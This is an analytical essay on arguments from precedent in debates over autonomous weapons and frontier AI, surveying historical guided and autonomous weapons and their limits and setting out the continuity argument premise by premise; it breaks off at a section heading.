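# Arguments from Continuity with Accepted Precedents in Debates over AI Autonomy

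## Precedent weapons and the argument from continuity

Debates over autonomous machines often depend on comparisons with older ones. When critics object to a new weapon or computer program that acts with little human direction, its defenders answer that people have lived with something similar for years.

Robert Work (2021) gave one of the fullest versions of this answer in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*. Work, US deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, wrote the paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation. His history starts in May 1943, when US forces first used the Mk-24 "Fido" torpedo in combat. An aircraft dropped the torpedo, which used underwater microphones to steer toward the noise of a German submarine. The history continues with a radar-guided glide bomb of 1945, the heat-seeking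 missile first fired in combat in 1958, the laser-guided bombs of the Vietnam War, and the Patriot and Aegis missile defences of the 1980s.

He concludes that weapons with autonomous functions have been reliable and safe in combat for eight decades, and that with proper use they can continue to make attacks more discriminate, meaning more likely to hit the intended target and spare everyone else. The paper then argues that the Pentagon should stay free to develop weapons with more advanced AI, including fully autonomous ones. It also opposes any blanket rule requiring a person to monitor every weapon in real time and be able to shut it off, because such a rule might push commanders back toward less precise, unguided weapons.

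### Autonomy and the steps of an attack

Readers learn very little from the word "autonomous" unless they know the task. Paul Scharre, who helped shape US policy on autonomous weapons while at the Pentagon, illustrated this in 2014 by comparing a toaster with a landmine (*Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*). Both use a simple mechanical switch and run without a person once set, but they do different jobs.

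In a weapon, the jobs are the steps of an attack, which soldiers call the "kill chain". Four of them matter most here. Detecting means picking up an object with a sensor. Identifying means working out what the object is, such as an enemy bomber or an airliner. Selecting means choosing that object as the one to attack. Engaging means firing and, with a guided weapon, steering it until it hits.

A machine can do some of these steps while a person does the others. Scharre describes a fighter pilot who attacks an aircraft too far away to see. Radar detects the aircraft, and a computer passes the data to the pilot, who has no picture of the target. The pilot weighs its altitude, its speed and the radio signals by which friendly aircraft identify themselves, and decides whether to shoot. With some missiles, the weapon then flies to a point in the sky, switches on its own seeker and homes in on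 whatever matches its settings. The pilot controls what it hits by timing and placing the shot so that only the intended aircraft lies within the seeker's view. In this case, computers do the detecting, much of the identifying and all of the steering, while the pilot selects the target.

Scharre thought selection was the right step to worry about, and he noted that the Pentagon, Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross did too. That agreement has lasted. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call it the "standard" view that an autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without human input at the time. Government experts who meet under a UN weapons convention agreed in 2026 on similar wording for lethal systems. The word "select" can mislead because it sounds like judgement, when most of these weapons match a sensor reading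 to a target profile, the pattern (such as a radar emission or an engine sound) that the weapon treats as a target.

### Semi-autonomous, human-supervised and autonomous weapons

The most widely cited definitions come from the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) is one of several works that treat its wording as the usual starting point. Human Rights Watch (2023), a leading opponent of autonomous weapons, found that the 2023 edition keeps the core definition of the 2012 edition. That definition may soon change, because in June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

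A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human has selected. With a heat-seeking missile, for example, a pilot selects one enemy plane and the missile pursues it. The directive counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a model of tank, so a weapon that a crew sends out to hit any tank of a certain type is not semi-autonomous.

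A human-supervised system acts on its own while a human watches and can stop it. One example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that many warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles. When more missiles arrive than the crew can handle, an operator turns on the automatic mode, and the gun finds and fires at them by itself. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* said that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, and gave the Phalanx as the example. Supervision has limits, though, and Scharre points out that the crew may learn of a malfunction only after the system has fired at the wrong thing.

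Under the US directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Israel's Harpy drone fits this definition. Its crew launches it toward an area where they expect enemy radars, and it circles there. When it detects a radar signal that matches its target profile, it dives into the source. Weapons that wait over an area like this are called loitering munitions. Nobody on the launching side chooses or knows in advance which radar the Harpy will destroy. The US definition also covers human-supervised weapons, so it includes the Phalanx in automatic mode, which has a supervisor, unlike the Harpy.

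A weapon's class depends on how people use it as well as on how it works. Scharre writes that the Harpy's seeker may function in the same way as that of an ordinary missile that a pilot fires at a known radar. But the Harpy flies for longer and searches a wider area, and its crew launches it without a particular radar in mind. People can also use a weapon with less autonomy than its technology allows. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius drones of the US arms company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission unaided. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final call on each attack, which makes the Altius a semi-autonomous weapon in practice.

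Work's eight decades of precedents look less uniform when sorted into these classes. By his own account, Fido and the homing weapons after it were semi-autonomous, since a human selected the target and the weapon finished the attack. His examples of weapons that selected targets without human supervision are few and much later. The US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that released a homing torpedo, in 1979. An anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile followed in the early 1980s but was never used in combat. LOCAAS passed its tests in the years after the 1991 Gulf War, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high. In most of the combat use that Work cites, therefore, people chose the targets.

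Work acknowledges that the United States has pursued autonomous weapons "only for rigidly prescribed situations". He treats this caution as support for his argument, because a department that was willing to drop LOCAAS has shown that it can judge the next weapon too. This is a reason to trust the department, separate from the weapons' safety record, and it would hold only as long as the department stays as cautious as it was.

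### The continuity argument

A continuity argument is an argument that a new system is acceptable, or needs no new rule, because it resembles one that people already accept. It has three parts: an accepted earlier system, called the precedent system; a claimed likeness between it and the new system; and a conclusion about how to treat the new system. In Work's paper, the precedent systems are Fido and its successors, and the likeness is that a person starts the attack and the weapon completes it. Work concludes that the Pentagon may extend this practice under the seven principles for use in combat that he proposes.

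The same kind of argument can support a much weaker conclusion than Work's, or a much stronger one. In 2014, Scharre was responding to activists who wanted a minimum standard of "meaningful human control" over every use of force. Some of the proposed standards were so strict that homing munitions would have failed them, even though every major military used these munitions and nobody was objecting. He inferred that standards this strict must have missed whatever is new about autonomous weapons. This inference doesn't show that any particular new weapon is acceptable, and Scharre said in the same essay that more autonomy in future weapons raises hard questions.

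Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, goes much further. He points to the Aegis destroyers and the guns that protect almost every US ship, and says that Americans have lived with "systems that act out our will autonomously for decades" (Dougherty, in *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey*). He argues that people who want to keep Pandora's box closed are too late, because it has been open since before the Vietnam War. This version of the argument hardly depends on whether people accepted the earlier weapons. It concludes that refusing autonomous weapons is no longer possible, which would need its own support, since governments do sometimes withdraw weapons or forbid new uses of old ones.

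Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, offer a recent example in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026. The article responds to a draft defence bill in which the Senate had put dozens of pages of detailed rules on AI and autonomous weapons. They write that few people understand how much autonomy military systems already contain. Their examples begin in 1916 with an "electric dog" that followed light, whose inventor hoped to guide boats and torpedoes the same way, and continue through the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, the guided bombs of Vietnam and the Patriot. They want lawmakers to ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. The list shows that the subject is old, but it mixes bombs that humans aimed at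 particular bridges with a missile system that can fire on its own. Examples as different as a light-following cart and the Patriot have little in common for any new weapon to share.

Officials and company founders make the argument in public, but it also comes up in the routine work of military lawyers and reviewers. Under the US directive, a modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new review by senior officials only if it differs substantially from the approved one, for example in its algorithms, targets or intended environment. A reviewer who rules that the old approval still covers the new version has made a continuity argument, with the approved weapon as the precedent system.

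Opponents also argue from precedents, including the landmine. A mine attacks whatever sets it off, and most of the world's governments have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty, so opponents can treat a new weapon's likeness to mines as a reason to reject it. Luckey instead uses mines to argue for putting more intelligence into weapons. According to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anduril founder Palmer Lucky*, he says there is no moral high ground in a mine that cannot tell a school bus from Russian armour. Both sides can find precedents among autonomous weapons because the standard definition is broad enough, as Lundgren and Wood observe, to include both missile interceptors and landmines.

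### The same move in debates over frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Unlike the software in a Phalanx, which does one job, one of these models can answer questions, write programs and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Horowitz and Kahn treat frontier AI safety and autonomous weapons as separate problems and doubt that large language models add much to a weapon yet.

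The form of argument is nevertheless familiar in both places. Suppose critics warn that a new model will explain how to make a dangerous chemical. Its developer can reply that a web search already turns up the same information. Web search is the precedent, the likeness is that both provide the information, and the conclusion is that the model needs no special restriction. A critic will want to know whether the model does anything the search engine does not, such as working out why an attempt failed.

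The two debates met in early 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic accepted partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and allowed that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. But it refused to supply its models for fully autonomous weapons because it considered frontier AI "simply not reliable enough". The company was in effect denying that these weapons were like older automatic ones, which run on what the ChinaTalk speaker called "essentially deterministic" software that responds to the same input the same way each time. The older weapons' record of reliability is therefore little evidence that a weapon running on a general-purpose model would be reliable.

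Any two machines resemble each other in some respect, but it is harder to know why people accepted the older one. Work attributes the CAPTOR mine's low risk mostly to its surroundings. No civilians live or travel in the deep sea, the mine's sensor ignored ships on the surface, and the crews of friendly submarines knew where the mines lay and kept away. These were its conditions of acceptance, the limits and circumstances under which people were willing to tolerate it. A weapon built for city streets could select targets exactly as CAPTOR did and meet none of these conditions, while a weapon that stays in deep water could run entirely new software and meet them all. Anyone comparing a new weapon or AI model with an accepted one therefore has to identify which similarities are reasons to accept the new system.

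## How the precedent weapons worked and what limited them

Lists of precedent weapons usually give little more than each weapon's name and date. To judge whether a new weapon is like an old one, a reader also needs to know how large an area the old one searched, for how long, and what its crew decided before releasing it. These limits mattered a great deal because the sensors were crude.

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that target-recognition software had worked by simple matching against stored patterns since the 1970s. Nearly all the systems surveyed could recognise only large, distinctive military objects, such as tanks, aircraft, submarines and radars. The software ignores anything that doesn't match, which gives everything else some protection. But it cannot detect whether civilians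 are standing next to the target, and its false detections rise sharply in bad weather or against a cluttered background. Designers and commanders therefore had to rely mostly on safeguards outside the software.

### Homing torpedoes

The US Navy asked scientists to look into a homing torpedo for aircraft in late 1941, because aircraft were very bad at destroying German submarines. The resulting torpedo, the Mk 24 or Fido, sank its first submarine in mid-May 1943. That was 17 months after work began, according to the Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946*.

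Fido was a seven-foot, battery-powered torpedo with four hydrophones (underwater microphones) spaced around its middle at the left, right, top and bottom. Its body blocked sound from the far side, so a submarine to the left produced a stronger signal in the left hydrophone than in the right one. A circuit subtracted one signal from the other and turned the rudder toward the stronger. The top and bottom hydrophones steered the torpedo up and down in the same way. Fido held a fixed depth until a strong enough sound reached it. According to Military Wiki's *Mark 24 mine*, it also circled until then.

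The torpedo's target profile was underwater noise above a certain strength, most of it from propellers. A friendly ship would have matched this profile as well as a German submarine did, so the designers made the depth control override the hydrophones and bring the torpedo back down if it rose to within about 40 feet of the surface. This protected ships, but also any submarine that stayed on the surface.

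The battery limited how long the torpedo could search for a target. The Navy had asked for a torpedo that could run for 5 to 15 minutes at 12 knots, and Military Wiki lists the finished weapon's endurance as 10 minutes and its range as 4,000 yards. Commanders also barred Allied aircraft from dropping homing torpedoes while working alongside anti-submarine ships. There were still near accidents, including one in which a homing torpedo chased the British aircraft carrier HMS Biter.

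The aircrew decided what to attack. In August 1943, for example, the commander of the German submarine U-66 chose to stay on the surface and fight off an American aircraft. The pilot attacked the submarine with two depth bombs and a Fido torpedo, which missed, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. By the time a Fido began to search, someone had already found a submarine and flown to it, so the torpedo only had to make up for an inaccurate drop and the submarine's later movements.

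A US Navy study of August 1946, quoted on the submarine enthusiasts' website Subsim, counted 340 Fidos launched in 264 attacks. Crews launched 204 against submarines, and the Naval Submarine League credits the weapon with 37 sinkings, about one for every five or six of those launches. Crews launched the other 136 at something else, presumably false contacts in many cases. So the people who chose the targets also made many mistakes, and the ceiling and the short run helped keep those mistakes from doing harm.

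The Navy then adapted Fido for submarines to fire at the escort ships hunting them. Because the torpedo now had to hit surface ships without endangering the submarine that launched it, engineers replaced the ceiling with a floor, a depth below which it would not home. Submarines fired 106 of these torpedoes at escorts and scored 33 hits. The two versions had nearly the same homing system, but Fido's ceiling would have made it useless to the submarines, and the new version would have endangered ships if aircraft had dropped it.

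Germany had its own acoustic torpedo, the T5, which the Germans called Zaunkönig (wren) and the Allies called the Gnat. U-boats first used it in September 1943 against North Atlantic convoys, according to Sternhell and Thorndike's 1946 report for the US Navy, *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II*. Two hydrophones in the nose pointed slightly to the left and right, and the rudder swung toward whichever received the louder sound. The T5 ran at about 24 knots for up to 5,700 metres, according to the reference site NavWeaps. At that speed, the full distance takes under eight minutes. British wartime notes in the U-boat Archive's *German U-Boat Torpedoes and Mines* put the absolute limit at 15 minutes.

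The T5 could home only at fairly short range. The British notes give an estimate of about 300 yards for detecting an escort moving at 15 knots. American tests on captured torpedoes later found a range of more than 600 yards. The U-boat's crew therefore had to find a ship first and aim the torpedo to meet it. Depending on whether the ship was approaching or moving away, they also set the torpedo either to circle or to resume its original course if it lost the sound.

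*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) concludes that crews used the T5 much like an unguided projectile, with a sensor added to correct their aim. Launching it into open ocean in the hope of finding a target would have wasted a torpedo. The paper treats the T5 as the first guided munition, though Fido sank a submarine four months before the T5 went into action.

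The T5 also homed on whatever made the right kind of noise. Allied ships began towing pairs of steel bars about 200 yards behind them, which knocked together and made far more noise than the ship's propellers. Sternhell and Thorndike counted 51 probable T5 hits by the end of the war in Europe, 32 on anti-submarine ships and 19 on merchant vessels. Only seven of the ships were towing a noisemaker when hit. Allied records covered few of the torpedoes that missed, so these figures cannot give a hit rate, but Sternhell and Thorndike thought only a small percentage of the T5s fired had hit anything.

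The T5 could also home on the propellers of the U-boat that fired it. The torpedo ran straight for its first 400 or 500 metres (accounts differ), and its hydrophones could not steer it during this run. According to the history site WW2DB, standing orders still told crews to dive to 60 metres and stop their engines after firing, which is good evidence that the German navy took the risk seriously. The site also reports speculation that U-972 sank after its own T5 turned back on it, though nobody has confirmed this.

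Both torpedoes could attack things that nobody had chosen. Crews kept this rare by finding a target before releasing the weapon, which would run for only a few minutes. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 added a legal limit, prohibiting torpedoes that do not become harmless once they miss (Nasu and Letts, 2020, *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*).

### The CAPTOR mine

CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", was a sea mine that released a homing torpedo, whereas an ordinary mine explodes where it lies. The torpedo sat in a capsule anchored to the floor of the deep ocean. The mine's sonar pointed upward and responded only to a particular type of submarine sound. In a war with the Soviet Union, the capsule would have opened when a submarine making that sound came near, and the torpedo would have homed in on it.

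People decided where to put the mine and when to activate it, but nobody chose which submarine it would attack. The mine could also wait far longer than the few minutes a wartime torpedo had, so the crew's knowledge of what was nearby would be long out of date by the time it fired.

Work credits empty waters for CAPTOR's low risk, and the capsule also reduced risk by staying where the crew had put it. Scharre and Horowitz note that whoever lays a mine may not know which vessel will set it off but does know where it will explode. With CAPTOR, that location was somewhat less certain because the torpedo could leave the capsule and chase a target. Scharre and Horowitz therefore consider such mines arguably closer to loitering munitions than to ordinary mines.

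The Cold War ended without the fighting the US Navy had built CAPTOR for, and the Navy has since retired its mines of this kind. CAPTOR has no record in battle, so the case for its safety rests on its design and setting. Russia and China had a similar weapon, the PMK-2, in service when Scharre and Horowitz wrote.

### The Harpy and the HARM missile

Israel began to develop the Harpy after its 1982 war in Lebanon, where it had used decoy drones and radar-homing missiles with great success against air defences. The Harpy's crew programs an area and a route before launch. When the weapon arrives, its seeker switches on and picks up radar signals. SIPRI reports that the software may also apply preset rules about which kinds of radar to attack first, and which to attack if those don't appear.

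The American HARM (high-speed anti-radiation missile) also homes on radar signals, and Scharre and Horowitz compare its flight time with the Harpy's. HARM has a maximum range of 90 kilometres and flies at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy can cover 500 kilometres at no more than 185 kilometres an hour, which takes at least 2.7 hours, or 36 times as long. A later version, the Harpy NG, can loiter for nine hours, 120 times as long as a HARM's flight.

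The difference in area is harder to state because it depends on how widely the seeker can detect a radar. Suppose, for illustration, that the Harpy's seeker covers a strip 10 kilometres wide. Over 500 kilometres of flight it could search up to 5,000 square kilometres, though less if it had to travel to the search area or crossed the same ground twice. HARM also covers a sizeable distance, but it flies in one direction and has no time to search. If no radar lies within its field of view when the seeker switches on, the missile will probably run out of fuel and miss. According to Scharre and Horowitz, a crew must therefore know of a specific radar before firing. The Harpy can stay in the air long enough to search for radars whose location nobody knows, so no person needs to choose a specific one.

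The Harpy's mistakes are rare partly because its crew confines it to a set area and partly because it targets radar emissions, an unusually distinctive profile that people, buses and houses don't have. Militaries appear more careful when the profile is less distinctive. SIPRI found that the Harpy's newer relatives had both a fully autonomous mode and a mode in which an operator could stop the attack until a few seconds before impact. Users seemed to reserve the autonomous mode for attacks on air defences and to prefer the other mode against targets such as armoured vehicles.

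A combat record for this family of weapons can therefore provide little evidence about autonomous target selection. Azerbaijan used the Harop, one of the newer members of the family, to hit six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, including a bus full of volunteers. Its forces reportedly used the mode that kept an operator involved, so the strikes did not test the autonomous mode.

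### Automatic air defence

Militaries automated air defence because attacks came too fast for people to handle. Research traces the American effort to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and later fear of atomic bombers. The first air defence computers helped crews track attackers and assign defences to them. By the 1980s, the Patriot and Aegis systems could, in some modes, run the whole sequence from detection to firing.

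A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, crosses the last five kilometres to a ship in about 17 seconds. In that time a crew member would have to notice the missile, judge what it was and approve the shot, and several missiles may arrive together. Scharre and Horowitz found that at least 30 countries used or were developing systems with supervised automatic modes. These countries had so far used them where there was too little time for anyone to approve each shot and still defend effectively.

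Phalanx protects a single ship at close range. When its radar detects an object, its computer checks, according to SIPRI, whether the object is getting closer, whether its predicted path will hit the ship, and how fast it is going. The gun fires only at objects heading for the ship within a set range of speeds, which the crew can adjust. An airliner passing at a distance should fail the second check. But none of the checks identifies the object, and guns of this type rarely carry the radio equipment that recognises friendly aircraft. A friendly aircraft flying straight at the ship within the set speeds could therefore meet the conditions for firing.

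Where a weapon is used also affects which targets militaries allow it to engage. Phalanx can fire at small attack boats as well as missiles, while Centurion, a similar land-based gun, fires only at incoming projectiles. SIPRI attributes the difference mainly to the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong thing.

Aegis and Patriot cover much larger areas, where they are more likely to encounter civilian or friendly aircraft. Aegis links a warship's radars and missiles, and its crew can use it for attack as well as defence. SIPRI reports that crews reserve its fully automatic mode for defending the ship against anti-ship cruise missiles. Whether Patriot fires automatically or waits for human approval depends on the kind of threat and how soon it will arrive. Operators of such systems also load in the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and mark zones where it is safe to fire.

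As a further safeguard, long-range systems send a radio challenge to an approaching aircraft. A correct reply shows that the aircraft is friendly, but silence does not show that it is hostile, because an airliner or a friendly aircraft with faulty equipment may also be silent. Patriot and Aegis can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. Human control has not prevented every disaster, however. In 1988, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.

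Scharre and Horowitz list several conditions these defences shared at the time. The defences protected bases or crewed vehicles, and they fired at missiles, rockets and aircraft rather than at people. Operators watched them in real time from the same ship or base, so they could physically disable a system that malfunctioned or that hackers had taken over. Even when operators were too late to stop a first wrong shot, they could prevent more.

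Weapons that attack people show how much the second of these conditions mattered. In SIPRI's survey, sentry guns were the only systems whose software picked out people as targets, and that software could not tell soldiers from civilians. The South Korean company DODAAM originally designed its Super aEgis II gun to do everything from detecting a person to firing by itself. Prospective customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire. According to DODAAM, every customer at that time used this mode, even though the gun could have operated as autonomously as a Phalanx.

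Estimates of how common automatic defences are depend on which systems are counted. SIPRI found automatic air defence systems in at least 89 countries, almost three times as many as Scharre and Horowitz found, but its list included systems that wait for a person to approve the launch. SIPRI also identified 154 systems that automated at least part of targeting. Of these, 49 could attack without direct human involvement, and most of those defended ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles. Defenders of autonomy are right that such weapons are widespread, but the evidence comes mainly from weapons that stay beside the people they protect and intercept projectiles already on their way.

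### Weapons that searched for targets

Lists of precedents tend to leave out weapons that search an area and attack what they find, though these most resemble the weapons now in dispute. Work's history does include two American examples.

Crews fired the Tomahawk anti-ship missile, or TASM, toward an enemy ship using a bearing and an estimated distance. By the time the missile arrived, the ship had moved. If the missile's radar found nothing there, the missile began a search pattern over the area that the ship could have reached at top speed since launch. During a half-hour flight, a ship making 30 knots could travel 15 nautical miles in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square nautical miles.

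The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM) does not fit neatly into the usual categories. The crew meant to hit a particular ship, as with a homing torpedo, but the missile might reach another ship first and attack it. The Navy retired TASM in the 1990s without having used it in combat, so its history is evidence that the United States was once willing to field a weapon of this kind, at least over open sea, but not of how often it would have hit the wrong ship.

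The Pentagon wanted the other example, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), to find mobile missile launchers, which hid, fired and drove off before anyone could strike them. LOCAAS could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its target library. It could search a larger area closer to its launch point because it would arrive with more fuel.

The fear of hitting the wrong target, which kept LOCAAS out of service, grew with the size of the search area and the length of the mission, according to Work. A radio link would have let a person check the target or call off the attack, but it would have cost more and an enemy could have interfered with it. SIPRI's account of LOCAAS and similar projects says they were also cancelled because of technical problems and cost, and reports that the US Air Force was reluctant to have a weapon it couldn't control at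 all times. So fear of mistakes was probably one of several reasons, although a central one.

The US Air Force did use a comparable weapon, the CBU-105 Sensor Fuzed Weapon, in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This bomb releases 40 small warheads with their own laser and infrared sensors. Each can pick out an armoured vehicle and attack it without further instructions. In principle, the warheads do much the same thing as LOCAAS, matching a vehicle to a profile and striking it.

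One CBU-105 covers an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet, while LOCAAS could search a box more than 2,000 times as large. The CBU-105's flight is also so short that it is useless unless the crew already knows where a group of enemy vehicles is. The US Department of Defense therefore counts it as semi-autonomous, since a person picks the group and the warheads divide the vehicles among themselves. With LOCAAS, nobody would have known whether the box held any launchers, or what else was in it.

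Germany and Britain also worked on loitering weapons that could attack without a person's approval, but SIPRI found that none of these projects had gone beyond development by 2017. Britain did field the Dual-Mode Brimstone, a missile that can search an assigned area for armoured vehicles and reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings by comparing radar images. The operator can guide it with a laser instead. Before launch, the operator has to judge whether friendly forces or civilians may be in the area. At least one military was therefore willing to field a search weapon for use on land, but its safety depended heavily on what the operator knew about the area beforehand.

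The table below brings together the weapons covered here. The figures are approximate, and several of them are maximum values.

| System | Target | Setting | Search area | Duration | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fido torpedo (1943) | Underwater noise, mainly from submarine propellers | Sea with no friendly anti-submarine ships working nearby | Up to 4,000 yards of running, below about 40 feet | About 10 minutes | Aircrew finds a submarine and drops the torpedo near it |
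| German T5 torpedo (1943) | Noise from ships' propellers | Sea around convoys | Up to 5,700 metres of running, with homing only near the target | Under 8 minutes at full speed | U-boat crew chooses a ship and aims at it |
| CAPTOR mine (1979) | A particular type of submarine sound | Deep water that friendly submarines avoid | Water around a fixed anchor point | As long as the mine remains active | Crew chooses the place and activates the mine |
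| HARM missile | Radar signals | Area around a known enemy radar | The seeker's field of view as the missile flies past | About 4.5 minutes | Crew chooses a specific radar |
| Harpy | Radar signals that match its target profile | Area where the crew expects enemy radars | A preset area, within 500 kilometres of flight | At least 2.7 hours at full range | Crew chooses the area and the kind of radar |
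| Phalanx | Objects heading for the ship within set speeds | Immediate surroundings of a ship | Close range only | Seconds for each attack, while the automatic mode is on | Crew turns on the automatic mode, watches and can stop it |
| Aegis, automatic mode | Anti-ship cruise missiles | Air around a warship | Much wider than for Phalanx | Seconds to minutes for each attack | Crew reserves this mode for self-defence and can stop it |
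| Patriot, automatic mode | Missiles and aircraft | Air above a defended area, with safe zones marked out | Much wider than for Phalanx | Seconds to minutes for each attack | Crew chooses the mode, supervises and can stop it |
| Tomahawk anti-ship missile (early 1980s; never used in combat) | Ships that its radar detects | Open sea | Wherever the intended ship could have gone since launch | From the end of the outward flight until fuel runs out | Crew gives a bearing and an estimated distance to one ship |
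| Sensor Fuzed Weapon (1999) | Armoured vehicles | Battlefield with a known group of vehicles | About 1,500 by 500 feet | Very short flight | Crew chooses the group of vehicles |
| LOCAAS (never fielded) | Vehicles that match its target library | Land where missile launchers may be hiding | 62 square miles, or more at shorter range | Until fuel runs out | Crew chooses the box and the types of target |

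## The argument laid out premise by premise

The limits that made these weapons tolerable rarely come up when people cite them as precedents. A continuity argument written out in full has a place for them:

1. The old system has feature F.
2. People accept the old system.
3. They accept it for reasons R.
4. The new system also has F, and R holds for it too.
5. No other difference between the two systems matters.

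So the new system is acceptable.

F is usually the feature that worries critics, such as selecting and engaging targets without further human action. R covers the conditions of acceptance and anything else that persuaded people to tolerate the old system.

Suppose a company offers a loitering munition that hunts for military trucks, and cites the Harpy as its precedent. Both weapons pick their own targets, so they share F. But people tolerate the Harpy partly because it attacks radar signals, which few civilian objects give off, whereas civilian trucks are common. The argument therefore fails at premise 4, even though the company described the Harpy accurately. A munition that hunted a new kind of air defence radar would satisfy premise 4. Critics would then need to point to another difference, such as software that could revise the weapon's target profile in flight, which would be an objection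 to premise 5.

Many public versions of the argument stop after premise 2. Palmer Luckey, for example, says that Americans have lived with autonomous defences for decades and goes straight to his conclusion. Horowitz and Kahn also stop there, after listing early devices, though they draw a more modest conclusion. For CAPTOR, Work goes further and explains that the mine carried little risk because it was laid in empty deep water. But that reason would apply to only a few of the weapons he wants the Pentagon to be free to develop.

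The short version shows at most that F doesn't make every weapon unacceptable. One acceptable weapon with F is enough to establish that, but it doesn't show which other weapons with F are acceptable. Similarly, the acceptability of surgery shows that cutting a person open isn't always wrong, but it doesn't justify cutting people open in other circumstances, because people accept surgery for reasons such as training and consent. Even the limited conclusion about weapons assumes that people were right to accept the old weapon, and premise 2 is only that they did.

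### Five conclusions of different strength

Defenders draw at least five different conclusions from these premises. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Conclusion | What a defender has to show | How a critic can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The thing is not new | An earlier system had F | Show that the defender describes F so broadly that the likeness is trivial |
| It is not unlawful in itself | Someone could lawfully use a system with F somewhere | Find a rule that forbids every use of F |
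| Objectors bear the burden of proof | People accept a system with F, for reasons that seem to hold for the new one | Name a plausible difference, or a rule that puts the burden on the developer |
| Existing rules suffice | The rules give workable answers for the new system, including when it fails | Find a likely case in which the rules give no answer |
| This system may be deployed | All five premises, for this system in this place | Show that any of the premises is false |

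People often show that a weapon isn't new, or isn't unlawful in itself, and then speak as if they had shown that an army may use it.

### Not new, and not unlawful in itself

Whether a weapon is new depends on how broadly one describes F. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) wrote in *Out of the Loop* that no autonomous weapon had "even left the drawing board". Crootof (2015) argued in *The Killer Robots Are Here* that such weapons were already in service. Both papers mostly concern the same weapons, but they classify them differently. Schmitt and Thurnher excluded Aegis and Patriot because a person supervises them, while Crootof counted any weapon capable of selecting and engaging targets, even if its users never switched that capability on. She compared such a weapon to a Roomba vacuum cleaner, which is still an autonomous robot even if its owner only ever uses the spot-cleaning mode.

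The legal dispute began with *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report in which Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons. It argued that these weapons seemed unable to follow the rule of distinction, which requires armed forces to tell military targets from civilians and attack only the military ones. Schmitt published a reply, which he and Thurnher expanded on in *Out of the Loop*.

Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that critics confuse unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of lawful ones. Biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy troops. A rifle is lawful, though shooting a prisoner with it is a crime. A weapon is unlawful in itself mainly if it causes suffering that serves no military purpose, if nobody can direct it at a military target, or if a treaty bans it.

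Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1990–91 Gulf War were too inaccurate to hit a military target inside a city reliably, so firing them at cities was unlawful. But Iraq could lawfully fire them at troops in open desert, so the missile itself was lawful. By the same reasoning, a machine that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian could lawfully attack tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping routes.

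Schmitt's argument that autonomous weapons are not inherently unlawful does not depend on precedent, because one imaginable lawful use is enough. Human Rights Watch later objected that "narrowly constructed hypothetical cases" should not make the weapons legitimate. Crootof thought Schmitt's case would have been stronger if he had used weapons already in service. She argued that armies were using autonomous weapons lawfully and with little criticism, so the class could not be inherently unlawful.

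She cites the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun on the border with North Korea, and the Guardium, an Israeli patrol vehicle. By her own account, armies reportedly use both with a person approving the use of force, so their use is weak evidence that either would be lawful when firing on its own. Crews supervise Phalanx and Aegis even in automatic mode, and Schmitt and Thurnher point out that Human Rights Watch had not proposed banning supervised weapons. The Harpy is a much better example because it has no supervisor, and she needs only one such example for this conclusion.

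The conclusion is narrow. Crootof concedes that critics have a better legal argument against autonomous weapons that attack people. Soldiers too badly wounded to fight are not lawful targets, and they are likely to be lying near soldiers who are still fighting. A machine that could not tell them apart might be unlawful in most battles. Phalanx avoids the problem because it fires at missiles and aircraft. So autonomous weapons as a class can be lawful even if most of those built to attack people are not.

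### Who has to prove a difference

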